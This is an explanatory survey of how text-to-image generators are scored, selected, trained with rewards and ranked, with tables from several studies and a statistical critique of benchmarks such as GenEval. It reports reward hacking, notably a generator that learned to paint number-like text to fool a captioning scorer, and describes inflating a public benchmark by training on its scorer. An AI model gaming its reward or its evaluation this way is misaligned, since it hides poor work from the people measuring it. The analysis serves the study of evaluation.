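Choosing by each of the three scorers raised that scorer's own score the most. Choosing by Aesthetic Score lowered CLIPScore and vice versa, an effect that Ma and colleagues call *verifier hacking*. The Gemini rating still rose with every verifier, so the choices were probably better than random. The ensemble's lead in the Gemini rating is also more meaningful than its gains in the other three scores, which it used to choose outputs. But the Gemini rating comes from a model, and nobody checked these gains with human raters.

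Selection can also reduce variety. In an earlier test on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into categories, Ma and colleagues kept the generated images that a classifier matched most strongly to the requested category. The selected images were easier to recognise but more alike, and a verifier that scores one image at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

Ma and colleagues also tried more cautious searches, such as one that repeatedly makes small changes to the starting noise and keeps the best result. With the ensemble, this search raised the Gemini rating to 87.25, a smaller gain than picking from independent images gave. So at this budget, picking from independent images had not yet reached the point where quality starts to fall.

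Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, compared verifiers on more specific tasks. Their generator, Infinity-2B, builds an image in 13 steps from coarse to fine. They generated 195 images per prompt, let each verifier choose one, and measured the chosen images with the separate scorers of the T2I-CompBench++ benchmark:

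| Task | No verifier | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Ensemble | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Counts | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Complex prompts | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

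Choosing the prettiest of 195 images gave worse results on colour, texture and position than choosing one at random. CLIPScore didn't help with position at all, which fits its weak response to relations between objects. A version of the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision, fine-tuned to check images against prompts, was clearly the best verifier for position.

ImageReward's small lead on colour, shape and texture is less convincing. The original T2I-CompBench measures these three with a version of BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on, so the verifier and the benchmark may share some errors. The lead also disappeared when ImageReward broke ties between images that LLaVA-OneVision had rated equal, leaving the two verifiers within 0.01 of each other on all three.

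The verifiers differ greatly in speed. CLIPScore takes 14 ms to score an image, ImageReward 25 ms and LLaVA-OneVision 500 ms. Infinity-2B takes about 800 ms to generate an image, so generating 195 images takes 156 seconds. Scoring them adds about 3 seconds with CLIPScore and 98 seconds with LLaVA-OneVision. For a prompt about colours, the extra time LLaVA-OneVision takes might be better used to generate more candidates and score them with CLIPScore, but this is unlikely to help with a prompt about positions.

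Riise and colleagues also measured how the highest score grows as candidates are added, up to 500 per prompt. For Aesthetic Score, CLIPScore and ImageReward, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But when scores vary, the highest one rises as more are added, even if the scores are pure noise. Such a curve is therefore evidence about quality only if something other than the verifier measures the chosen images.

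### How a reward changes the generator

Best-of-N can only choose among images that the generator already produces. Training changes what the generator produces, so an image that originally appeared once in a million attempts can become the usual result.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats every denoising step as a decision. The generator turns a noisy picture $x_t$ into a slightly cleaner one, $x_{t-1}$, with some randomness, until it reaches the finished image $x_0$. Only the finished image receives a reward $r$. For a prompt $c$ and a generator with parameters $\theta$, training moves the parameters in the direction

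$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

The gradient of a step's log-probability points towards parameters that make the step more probable, and the reward scales the change, so steps that led to a high-scoring image become more likely. DDPO doesn't need the scorer's gradient, so the reward can come from any program that returns a number.

Many newer methods compare several images for the same prompt. GRPO, which researchers first developed for language models, replaces the reward $r_i$ of image $i$ with

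$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

using the mean and standard deviation of the group. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Training makes the first image's steps more likely and those of the last two less likely.

Rewards of 0.999, 0.996, 0.995 and 0.994 give the same four numbers. VQA-style scores often cluster near 1, so small differences that may be noise affect training as much as large ones. If all images in a group tie, the generator learns nothing from them.

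DDPO training also produced an early example of reward hacking. To reward alignment with the prompt, Black and colleagues had LLaVA describe each image and measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add writing that resembled the number to the image. This raised the reward because LLaVA accepted the writing in place of the right number of animals. This single example from 2023 doesn't show how often such reward hacking happens.

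### One generator trained on different rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a generator that also builds images step by step, with four different rewards and tracked a range of scores during training. One reward was HPS. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third came from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with the detector. For the three single rewards, the clear changes were:

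| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Object detector, alignment model |
| Object detector | Object detector | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| Alignment model | Alignment model | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |

DeQA measures image quality without using the prompt. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently with any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

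The images changed in ways that match the scores. Training on HPS produced bright, oversaturated pictures with busy backgrounds, while training on the detector or the alignment model produced simple scenes with centred objects. Deformed and duplicated objects were common with every reward, which fits the scorers' poor results on pairs of clean and flawed images. In the HPS run, the scores collapsed shortly after 1,200 of about 3,000 planned steps.

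Hong and colleagues report mixed results on the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o rates how well an image fits the prompt, how realistic it is and how good it looks. Every reward raised all three ratings for the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. HPS, for example, raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. For the seven-billion-parameter version, HPS improved looks but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly lowered the fit with the prompt. The detector reward also lowered realism.

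The small generator may have been so weak that almost any sensible reward improved it, while the larger one had less room to improve and could more easily get worse. Whatever the explanation, the same reward can help one generator and harm another, so success with one is limited evidence that the reward will help the next.

### Penalising artefacts

Hong and colleagues designed ArtifactReward to address the deformed objects. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". To improve the question, they gave a language model some of the images that were misclassified with the current wording and used it to generate rewordings. They kept the wordings that best separated clean images from flawed ones and repeated the process.

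Adding this score to the existing rewards gave the following WISE results for the larger Janus-Pro:

| Reward | Fit with the prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| Alignment model | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
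| Alignment model and ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Realism rose in every case. Visual appeal often fell, probably because ArtifactReward discouraged the strong colours that HPS had encouraged. How well the images matched the prompt changed little.

Human ratings would make the gain in realism more convincing. GPT-4o is a different model from the one behind ArtifactReward, but WISE's question about realism is close to what the generator was trained to optimise. If both models miss the same defects, a generator could learn to produce them without lowering either score.

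### Staying close to the original generator

Researchers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original. This discourages extreme changes, but it penalizes useful changes as well as harmful ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, for language models, the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did.

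Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, compared this penalty with other remedies on Stable Diffusion 3. They used two rewards, PickScore and the accuracy with which the generator writes requested text. Their own method retrains PickScore while the generator trains. A fixed rule measures text accuracy and leaves nothing to retrain, so there the method adds a second reward for resembling images from a stronger generator. Except for the combined reward, the two columns come from separate training runs:

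| Training | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Single reward | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Single reward with KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Both rewards combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Mao and colleagues' own method | 22.78 | 0.91 |

Training with PickScore as the only reward raised the score by 1.12 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 75% for the trained version. But human raters judged the trained version's image quality to be lower than before training. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because PickScore predicts overall preference, but a user would hardly expect lower quality from the score.

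The KL penalty prevented most of the rise in PickScore. Mao and colleagues report that a large penalty blocks improvement and a small one fails to prevent reward hacking. But their table has only one result for each reward, so it doesn't show whether a penalty in between would have worked.

### Combining rewards

Combining rewards can help if a change that inflates one score lowers another. But the generator can improve only on the reward that is easiest to raise. In Mao and colleagues' run with combined rewards, text accuracy reached 0.91, as high as when it was the only reward, while PickScore ended slightly below its starting value.

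Training a generator on several scorers is not necessarily safer than training it on one. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with an existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore and, in some stages, adds rewards for correct objects or text. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the resulting images beat those of the original FLUX.2-dev only 29% of the time. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore all build on CLIP, which may be one reason they did not correct each other's errors.

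### Scorers that learn during training

A fixed scorer keeps the same errors throughout training, so the generator has time to learn to exploit them. Mao and colleagues' adversarial method updates the scorer too. It compares the generator's images with eight reference images per prompt from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. When the new images' average reward exceeds that of the references, the method treats this as a sign that the scorer is overrating the new images, and retrains it to score the references higher.

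With PickScore as the starting point, this method and ordinary training reached almost the same score, 22.78 and 22.82. But when 12 expert raters compared the two generators on 100 prompts, they preferred the adversarial version's image quality 70% of the time, a difference that PickScore could not have revealed. The adversarial version still had some of PickScore's bias, because its images looked more attractive than the untrained generator's but had somewhat lower technical quality.

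Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with DINO, a network trained on pictures without captions. A small classifier on top of it learned to distinguish reference images from generated ones, and its output became the reward. Human raters preferred the new images to those the generator made before this training on looks, quality and alignment, with a win rate of 72.4% on looks. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward did not measure it.

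The generator may have improved simply because it had good examples to copy. As a test of that explanation, raters compared the adversarial version with one trained directly on the reference images, and they preferred the adversarial version more than 70% of the time on both looks and quality. The method still depends on its references, because it rewards images for resembling Qwen-Image's output, including any faults.

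### Votes, checklists and a veto

Ban and colleagues' October 2026 recipe uses several rewards for different purposes. Its preference scorer, the Arena reward model, was trained on about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators. Like PickScore and ImageReward, it uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but its network, Qwen3.6-27B, is much larger.

Two checklists cover what votes tend to miss. The first checks whether the image contains everything the prompt requests, using about 18 questions per prompt with the same dependencies between questions as in DSG. The second checks for unwanted additions. It applies only to strict prompts, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background", because extra details may be welcome for other prompts. When Ban and colleagues applied it to every prompt, the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%.

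The recipe standardises each reward so that none dominates because of its scale, then adds them with equal weights. It subtracts the average total for the same prompt from each image's total, then divides the result by the spread across the whole batch of prompts. Tiny differences between images for one prompt therefore stay small, unlike in GRPO.

After the first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures and found two recurring kinds. The generator added garbled text, or it turned requested drawings into something like photographs. They wrote a detector question for each fault and used the answers to veto the preference reward. If $z$ is the standardised preference reward and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

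$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0).$$

An image with garbled text and a reward of 1.2 gets 0, while one with a reward of −0.5 keeps it. Faultless images gain nothing, so the generator cannot increase its reward just by satisfying the detectors. The following win rates, in percent, are for FLUX.2-dev against its untrained version, according to two judges:

| Rewards | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
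| Arena reward model only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Both | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Both, plus checklist of unwanted additions | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| All of these, plus the veto | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 |

The last row shows the result of averaging the two generators' learned parameters, which requires no further training. Each figure has a margin of error of around 2.5 points. Combining votes with the first checklist clearly helped, since neither worked well alone. The veto made no measurable difference to the overall win rate, though clean text accounted for more of the wins when the veto was used.

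How the detectors enter the reward matters more. When Ban and colleagues added them as another reward instead of a veto, the win rate judged by Gemini dropped to 52.6%. This supports the idea that every added reward gives the generator something new to exploit, although each result comes from a single training run.

Arena reward models also improved with more training votes. The recipe without the veto reached win rates of 53.7%, 60.7% and 61.1% with reward models trained on about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes, and 64.2% with the full set. Most of this gain came from the increase from 10,000 to 100,000 votes.

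People also judged the results in blind votes on Arena. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1202, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the old version. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator trained with the recipe but without the veto, rose from 1204 to 1224, equivalent to winning about 53%. These votes are better evidence than another automatic score. But the training votes and prompts came from the same site, so the gains mainly show that the generators now suit Arena's users better.

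### Which gains count as evidence

A gain on the scorer used for selection or training is not independent evidence of better images. The normal model shows why a close relative of that scorer isn't either. Suppose a second scorer measures the winner of best-of-16. Its errors are as large as the first scorer's, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The winner's true quality is 1.25, and the average error in its first score is also 1.25, so the second scorer gives it an expected score of

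$$1.25 + 1.25\rho.$$

If the errors are unrelated, the second scorer's score is 1.25, the true quality. If $\rho$ is 0.8, its score is 2.25, almost as high as the first scorer's 2.50, so it appears to confirm the gain even though nearly half of the 2.25 is error.

Scorers can be related through a shared network, shared training data or a similar question. HPS and Aesthetic Score both use CLIP, so their joint rise in Hong and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in two unrelated scores would be. Related scorers can still disagree. PickScore also uses CLIP, but it didn't rise consistently in the same run.

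A verifier is sometimes trained on labels from the same benchmark that is later used to test it. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fast verifier that reads the generator's internal data instead of the finished image. Choosing among six images took 0.77 seconds in total, compared with 1.66 seconds for a standard verifier. The researchers trained both verifiers on about 118,000 images labelled by GenEval's automatic evaluator, then tested both on GenEval. The comparison between the two is fair because they had the same labels, and the time saved is real. But GenEval scores can't show how much either verifier improves the images, because both learned to predict the evaluator's labels, including its mistakes.

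Choosing which training checkpoint to report is also a form of best-of-N. Ban and colleagues saved each generator at five points in training and reported the one with the highest win rate as judged by Gemini, on the same 1,000 prompts used for the final result. This favours checkpoints that did well on those prompts by chance or that Gemini overrates. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the best version's win rate was 60.1%, down from 66.0% on the original 1,000. The 791 prompts are also simpler and leave less room for improvement, so selection may explain only part of the drop.

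## Ranking generators and picking a winner

Developers choosing which version of a generator to release, and users choosing which generator to use, often rely on differences of a few points between average scores. Chance or a small bias can reverse these differences.

### From image scores to a ranking

A ranking by average score depends partly on the choice of prompts, even if people do all the judging. On GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues found that Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got counts right about equally often, at 70.3% and 70.1%. On verbs, such as one animal chasing another, Gemini scored 86.7% and Qwen-Image 71.1%. More prompts with verbs would increase Gemini's overall lead.

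Rewriting the prompts also changed which generator came first. With the original prompts, people judged 31.0% of Gemini's images and 26.8% of Qwen-Image's correct. When a language model first added detail to the prompts, Qwen-Image led by 35.8% to 32.3%. Neither lead is convincing, because each figure comes from about 400 images, which makes the *standard error* of each difference (the typical size of an error due to chance) a little over 3 points.

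### Four generators and three seeds

In Zhang and Wan's seed test, which used four generators and 1,000 captions of everyday photographs, Stable Diffusion 3 came first under every scorer and seed. The table shows the closest pair under each scorer:

| Scorer | Pair | Seed 42 | Seed 3407 | Seed 5096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | PixArt-Sigma / SDXL | 87.04 / 86.63 | 87.16 / 86.01 | 86.72 / 85.77 |
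| DSG | PixArt-Sigma / SDXL | 90.52 / 89.68 | 90.53 / 90.04 | 89.99 / 90.44 |
| CLIPScore | PixArt-Sigma / Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.78 / 25.76 | 25.71 / 25.58 | 25.75 / 25.76 |

The order changed with the third seed under DSG and CLIPScore. VQAScore ranked all four generators the same way each time.

Zhang and Wan conclude that a scorer whose ranking changes with the seed is less trustworthy. But they used only three seeds, so VQAScore's stability could be partly luck. Its smallest gap between two generators was 0.41 points, while its average for Stable Diffusion 1.5 moved by 1.5 points between seeds. A stable ranking can also be wrong. For example, sorting the generators by image file size might give the same order every time. Zhang and Wan don't assume that VQAScore's order is correct.

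### A significant lead with half of the wins

Zhang and Wan also used a paired t-test, which checks whether an average difference is large compared with its standard error. If the differences between two generators' scores on $N$ prompts have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, then

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 1,000 prompts, researchers usually call a difference significant if $t$ is above about 2 or below about −2. If the two generators had the same true average, $t$ would be that far from zero about 5% of the time.

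PixArt-Sigma's lead of 1.15 points over SDXL in VQAScore was significant, yet PixArt-Sigma scored higher than SDXL on only 49% of prompts and lower on 50%. Even Stable Diffusion 3, which led SDXL by about 4.5 points, scored higher than SDXL on only 60% of prompts.

A generator can have a higher average score without winning more prompts if its wins are larger than its losses. Suppose it wins 490 prompts by 12 points each and loses 510 by 9 points each. Its average lead is 1.29 points, and $t$ is 3.9, well above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

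The share of wins may be more useful to someone who wants to know which generator will do better on the next prompt. But it counts a win of 0.996 to 0.994 the same as a win of 0.95 to 0.10. VQAScores often cluster near 1, so many wins may be noise. The average depends more on prompts where one generator clearly failed, and those prompts probably matter more to a user. Zhang and Wan's 49% is therefore a reason to look at the individual results, but it doesn't show that the two generators are equally good.

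A statistically significant difference between generators can also be due to the scorer's bias. CLIPScore rated SDXL significantly higher than PixArt-Sigma, while VQAScore significantly favored PixArt-Sigma. At most one of these rankings can be correct about which generator follows prompts better. Using more prompts would reduce the chance error in both results, but the rankings could still disagree.

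### How GenEval judges an image

*GenEval* uses 553 short prompts made from templates to test six tasks: one object, two objects, counts from two to four, colours, positions, and two objects with different colours. The object detector Mask2Former finds the objects and their outlines. A program then checks counts by comparing the number of detected objects with the number requested, and checks positions by comparing the centres of the boxes around the objects.

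To check colours, the program cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose among descriptions such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue car". An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. The final score is the average of the six task averages.

In 2023, GenEval's scores matched human raters' judgments 83% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 88% of the time. The researchers had tuned it to images from that period. Its object detector reported too many objects on counting prompts, so they raised the detector's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. This increased agreement with people on counts from 0.37 to 0.65 (Cohen's kappa). A threshold that works well for one set of generators may be too strict or too lenient for later ones.

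The researchers also knew that GenEval had trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind, objects with holes, and simple drawings. Its detector was trained on MS-COCO photographs, which rarely look like clip art.

### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues compared GenEval with human judgments of images from eight generators. Each generator made one image for each of 553 prompts, and six of them made a second set from expanded prompts. Three people judged each image in these 14 sets, giving 23,226 annotations, and the majority decided whether the image was correct.

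The table shows the results for the original prompts. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the differences between the rounded scores. The last column shows what the gap would be if GenEval made each kind of error at the same rate for every generator.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | Gap with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
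| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 10.3 |

GenEval's score was 2.4 points too high for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement *benchmark drift* and attribute it to newer images that look less like the detector's training photographs. For example, the detector labelled a dining table generated by Bagel as a bench. It also labelled a correctly drawn toothbrush above a bus as a bird, perhaps because toothbrushes in MS-COCO are usually in bathrooms or people's hands.

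The last column suggests another reason for much of the growth. Suppose GenEval always passes 88% of correct images and 13% of incorrect ones. If $q$ is the true share of correct images, the gap is

$$q - \big(0.88q + 0.13(1-q)\big) = 0.25q - 0.13.$$

Even with fixed error rates, the gap grows as generators improve, because there are more correct images to reject and fewer incorrect ones to pass by mistake. The fixed rates were chosen to fit the table, so they don't prove that GenEval's real error rates stayed the same. But they roughly reproduce the observed gaps for most generators, so the growth alone is weak evidence that the detector handles newer images worse. The evidence is stronger for FLUX.1-dev and Gemini, whose gaps are much larger than the fixed rates would produce. These two also had the largest gaps on expanded prompts, at 15.7 and 14.6 points.

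The audit's starting point is uncertain too. In the original *GenEval* study, people scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 57 and GenEval scored it at 50, whereas in the audit GenEval's score was higher than people's. The two studies used different raters, questions and images. The increase within the audit is more reliable because Kamath and colleagues used one procedure for all eight generators.

### Bagel above Gemini

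GenEval scored Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, but people scored Gemini 5.4 points above Bagel. The rankings differ because GenEval underrated Gemini by 17.7 points and Bagel by only 8.9.

To check whether chance could explain this, we can estimate the standard error of a share $p$ of correct images among $n$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For GenEval's scores, with $n = 553$, the standard errors are 1.7 points for Bagel and 1.8 for Gemini. The standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.8^2}$, or about 2.5. GenEval's 3.4-point lead for Bagel is only 1.3 times as large, so it could be chance. The corresponding standard error for the human scores is 1.8 points, and Gemini's lead is three times that. (This treats the two sets of images as independent. Because both generators used the same prompts, the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.)

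The 8.8-point difference in GenEval's errors is also unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error depends on how often GenEval and the raters disagreed about individual images. In the worst case, where GenEval passed every image that people rejected, the standard error would be 3.3 points, and the difference would still be 2.6 times the standard error.

Across all eight generators, GenEval put 25 of the 28 pairs in the same order as people did, a rank correlation of 0.90. It ranked Qwen-Image first, which was reasonable, since people scored Qwen-Image within a point of Gemini. GenEval could distinguish a 2022 generator from a 2025 one, but it was much less reliable for choosing among the latest generators, which is what most people use a leaderboard for.

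With expanded prompts, people scored the four newest generators between 94.8 and 96.7. The standard error of a difference is about 1.2 points, so even a perfect scorer could hardly rank them on this benchmark. GenEval scored them between 79.6 and 87.2, which made the differences between them still look large.

Researchers have kept using GenEval since the audit. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly revises an image to fit its prompt, reports a state-of-the-art score of 0.94. With the fixed error rates above, even a flawless generator would score 0.88. RAISE uses vision tools to check its images, so it may produce images that suit the detector unusually well.

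*EPIC* (2026), another method for improving images during generation, scored lower than RAISE on GenEval. Its researchers used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its images that GenEval had marked wrong, and the model rated 190 of them correct. This supports the audit, but no person checked those ratings, and nobody rechecked the images that GenEval had marked correct. The researchers also had a reason to look for errors in GenEval, because their method had scored lower on it.

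### VQA-style scorers also become outdated

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore and the geometric version of Soft-TIFA with three models from the Qwen family. The AUROCs for all eight generators together were:

| Vision-language model | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
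| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4% | 94.5% |

VQAScore agreed well with people on generators older than its vision-language model, but less and less on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images interfere less with a simple question about one atom than with a question about the whole prompt. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, which one broad question can easily miss. Qwen3-VL is newer than almost all of the generators in the test, so its good results don't show how it will do on generators released after it.

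Soft-TIFA's averages also distort the differences between generators. The geometric-mean version overestimated the share of correct images by amounts ranging from 2.7 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 13.6 for Gemini. It gave Gemini a lead of 10.8 points over Qwen-Image, compared with 4.2 in the human ratings. Its ranking matched the human one except that FLUX.1-dev fell from fourth to sixth. That change means little, because people had scored FLUX.1-dev within 1.3 points of the two generators that overtook it.

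The arithmetic version overestimated the share of correct atoms for the older generators, by 7.1 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but underestimated it by 1.6 points for Gemini. This narrowed the gap between these two generators from 50.7 points to 42.0. The arithmetic version can therefore make recent progress look smaller than it was, while the geometric version can make it look larger.

### Checking the scorer on each generator

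*TRACE-Bench* (2026) tested four judges on 400 images from two generators. The judges agreed with people on 85.4% to 88.4% of the checklist items, but these overall figures don't show whether a judge was equally strict with both generators.

*DefaultShift* (2026) checked this directly for a generator and two faster versions of it, called Turbo and LCM. Three people labelled each of 300 images. The automatic labels for colour were right 93.3% of the time for the original generator, 89.5% for Turbo and 90.7% for LCM. It found no evidence that accuracy was lower for the faster versions. But the 3.8-point difference between the original and Turbo has an uncertainty interval of −4.6 to 12.0 points, so the test could have missed a bias large enough to change a ranking.

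Checking a ranking with a second judge model is cheaper than collecting human ratings. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) ranks generators that combine several reference pictures into one image. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the top three stayed the same, while three generators below them changed order. This makes it less likely that the top three placed there because of one judge's quirks. But both judges used the same checklists, which Gemini had written, so both would miss any requirement that the checklists left out.

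### The best of many checkpoints

When developers choose among checkpoints that differ little, the highest score is partly luck. *GenEval* reports scores for five successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1: 0.41, 0.44, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.43. The standard deviation across seeds is about 0.01. If all five versions were equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would still average about 0.023. The observed gap is 0.03, so there is little reason to believe that the second version is the best.

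*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimated the standard error of Soft-TIFA's geometric score on GenEval 2, with one image per prompt, as 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest of their scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, for the same reason as in best-of-N. For FLUX.2-klein, that is 3.7 points, more than the gains of 2 to 3 points that many papers report on the original GenEval.

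Averaging four images per prompt cut the error for FLUX.2-klein to 1.2 points. Developers can also score the winning checkpoint again with new seeds and prompts, so that the final result doesn't include the luck that helped it win. This doesn't help if the checkpoint won because the scorer overrates its style. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* therefore also used a judge from another model family, though that judge answered the same questions as the first.

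Training a generator on the scorer that will later rank it creates a larger problem. GenEval's detector and code are public, so anyone can use them to compute a reward. Suppose two generators both get 80% of images right, and the scorer normally passes 88% of correct images and 13% of incorrect ones. Both generators score 73%. If training one of them on the scorer raises those pass rates to 95% and 30% for its images, its score rises to 82%. It now leads by 9 points, although its images are no more accurate. Testing with more seeds or prompts would not remove this lead.

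### Sending each prompt to a different generator

Some systems use scores to choose a generator for each prompt. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2024) gives an example of why this could help. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a higher average CLIPScore than PixArt-α on captions containing "car" (36.10 vs. 35.68) but a lower one on captions containing "dog" (36.37 vs. 37.24).

Their router learns such differences while it is in use. For a prompt $x$, it chooses the generator $g$ with the highest value of

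$$\hat\mu_g(x) + \eta\,\hat\sigma_g(x).$$

Here $\hat\mu_g(x)$ is the predicted CLIPScore, based on the generator's earlier scores for similar prompts, and $\hat\sigma_g(x)$ is the uncertainty of that prediction. The constant $\eta$ controls how much the router favours generators it has rarely used on such prompts. After each image, the router updates its predictions with the new score.

The possible gain in this example is small. If half the prompts are about dogs and half about cars, always using PixArt-α averages 36.46, and perfect routing averages 36.67. For comparison, adding 1 to every pixel value changed a single image's CLIPScore by 0.74 points on average in Zhang and Wan's test.

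The results for images are also circular, because Hu, Leung and Farnia used CLIPScore both to choose the generators and to measure success. If CLIPScore underrates one generator's images of dogs, the router learns to send dog prompts elsewhere, and its measured performance improves. Their experiments on code are more convincing, because the reward was whether the program passed its tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 55.91% of code-completion problems and Qwen-Plus solved 13.84%, but Qwen-Plus was better at translating C++ to Java, by 40.91% to 24.39%. Sending each kind of problem to the stronger model would clearly help.

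*Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also takes computation into account. Its router subtracts a penalty from each option's predicted score based on how much computation the option uses. On MS-COCO captions, the router's best average CLIPScore was 28.32 on the 100-point scale, compared with 28.20 for the best single option. In 100 repetitions with different training images, it beat the fixed option that used the same amount of computation almost every time. The router therefore reliably raises CLIPScore on these test prompts, but the 0.12-point gain is very small, and people might not notice it.

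How much computation the router saves depends heavily on the scorer. When the score measures sharpness, Li and colleagues report that the router matches SDXL with 100 denoising steps at 0.13% of the computation. But Infinity, the generator that needs the least computation, scores higher than SDXL on sharpness with about 0.13% of its computation, so the router can achieve this by sending every prompt to Infinity. With CLIPScore, Infinity scores only 25.9 to SDXL's 31.8 on the same prompts, and the router needs about half of SDXL's computation to match SDXL's score.

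Choosing by CLIPScore also ignores how varied a generator's images are, so *DAK-UCB* (2026) adds a measure of diversity to the router's objective.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Human votes avoid the bias of automatic scorers. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 24 leaderboards, and the two for text-to-image generators both relied on votes. Visitors compare two outputs without knowing which generators made them, and the site usually combines the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. New image styles can confuse an old detector but don't confuse voters, and new prompts keep the test from becoming too easy.

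But votes measure what voters like on the prompts they see. A generator that follows difficult prompts well can still rank low, as recraft-v4 did in Ban and colleagues' comparison. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly argues that votes on language models reward answers that persuade typical users, not performance on long, consequential tasks.

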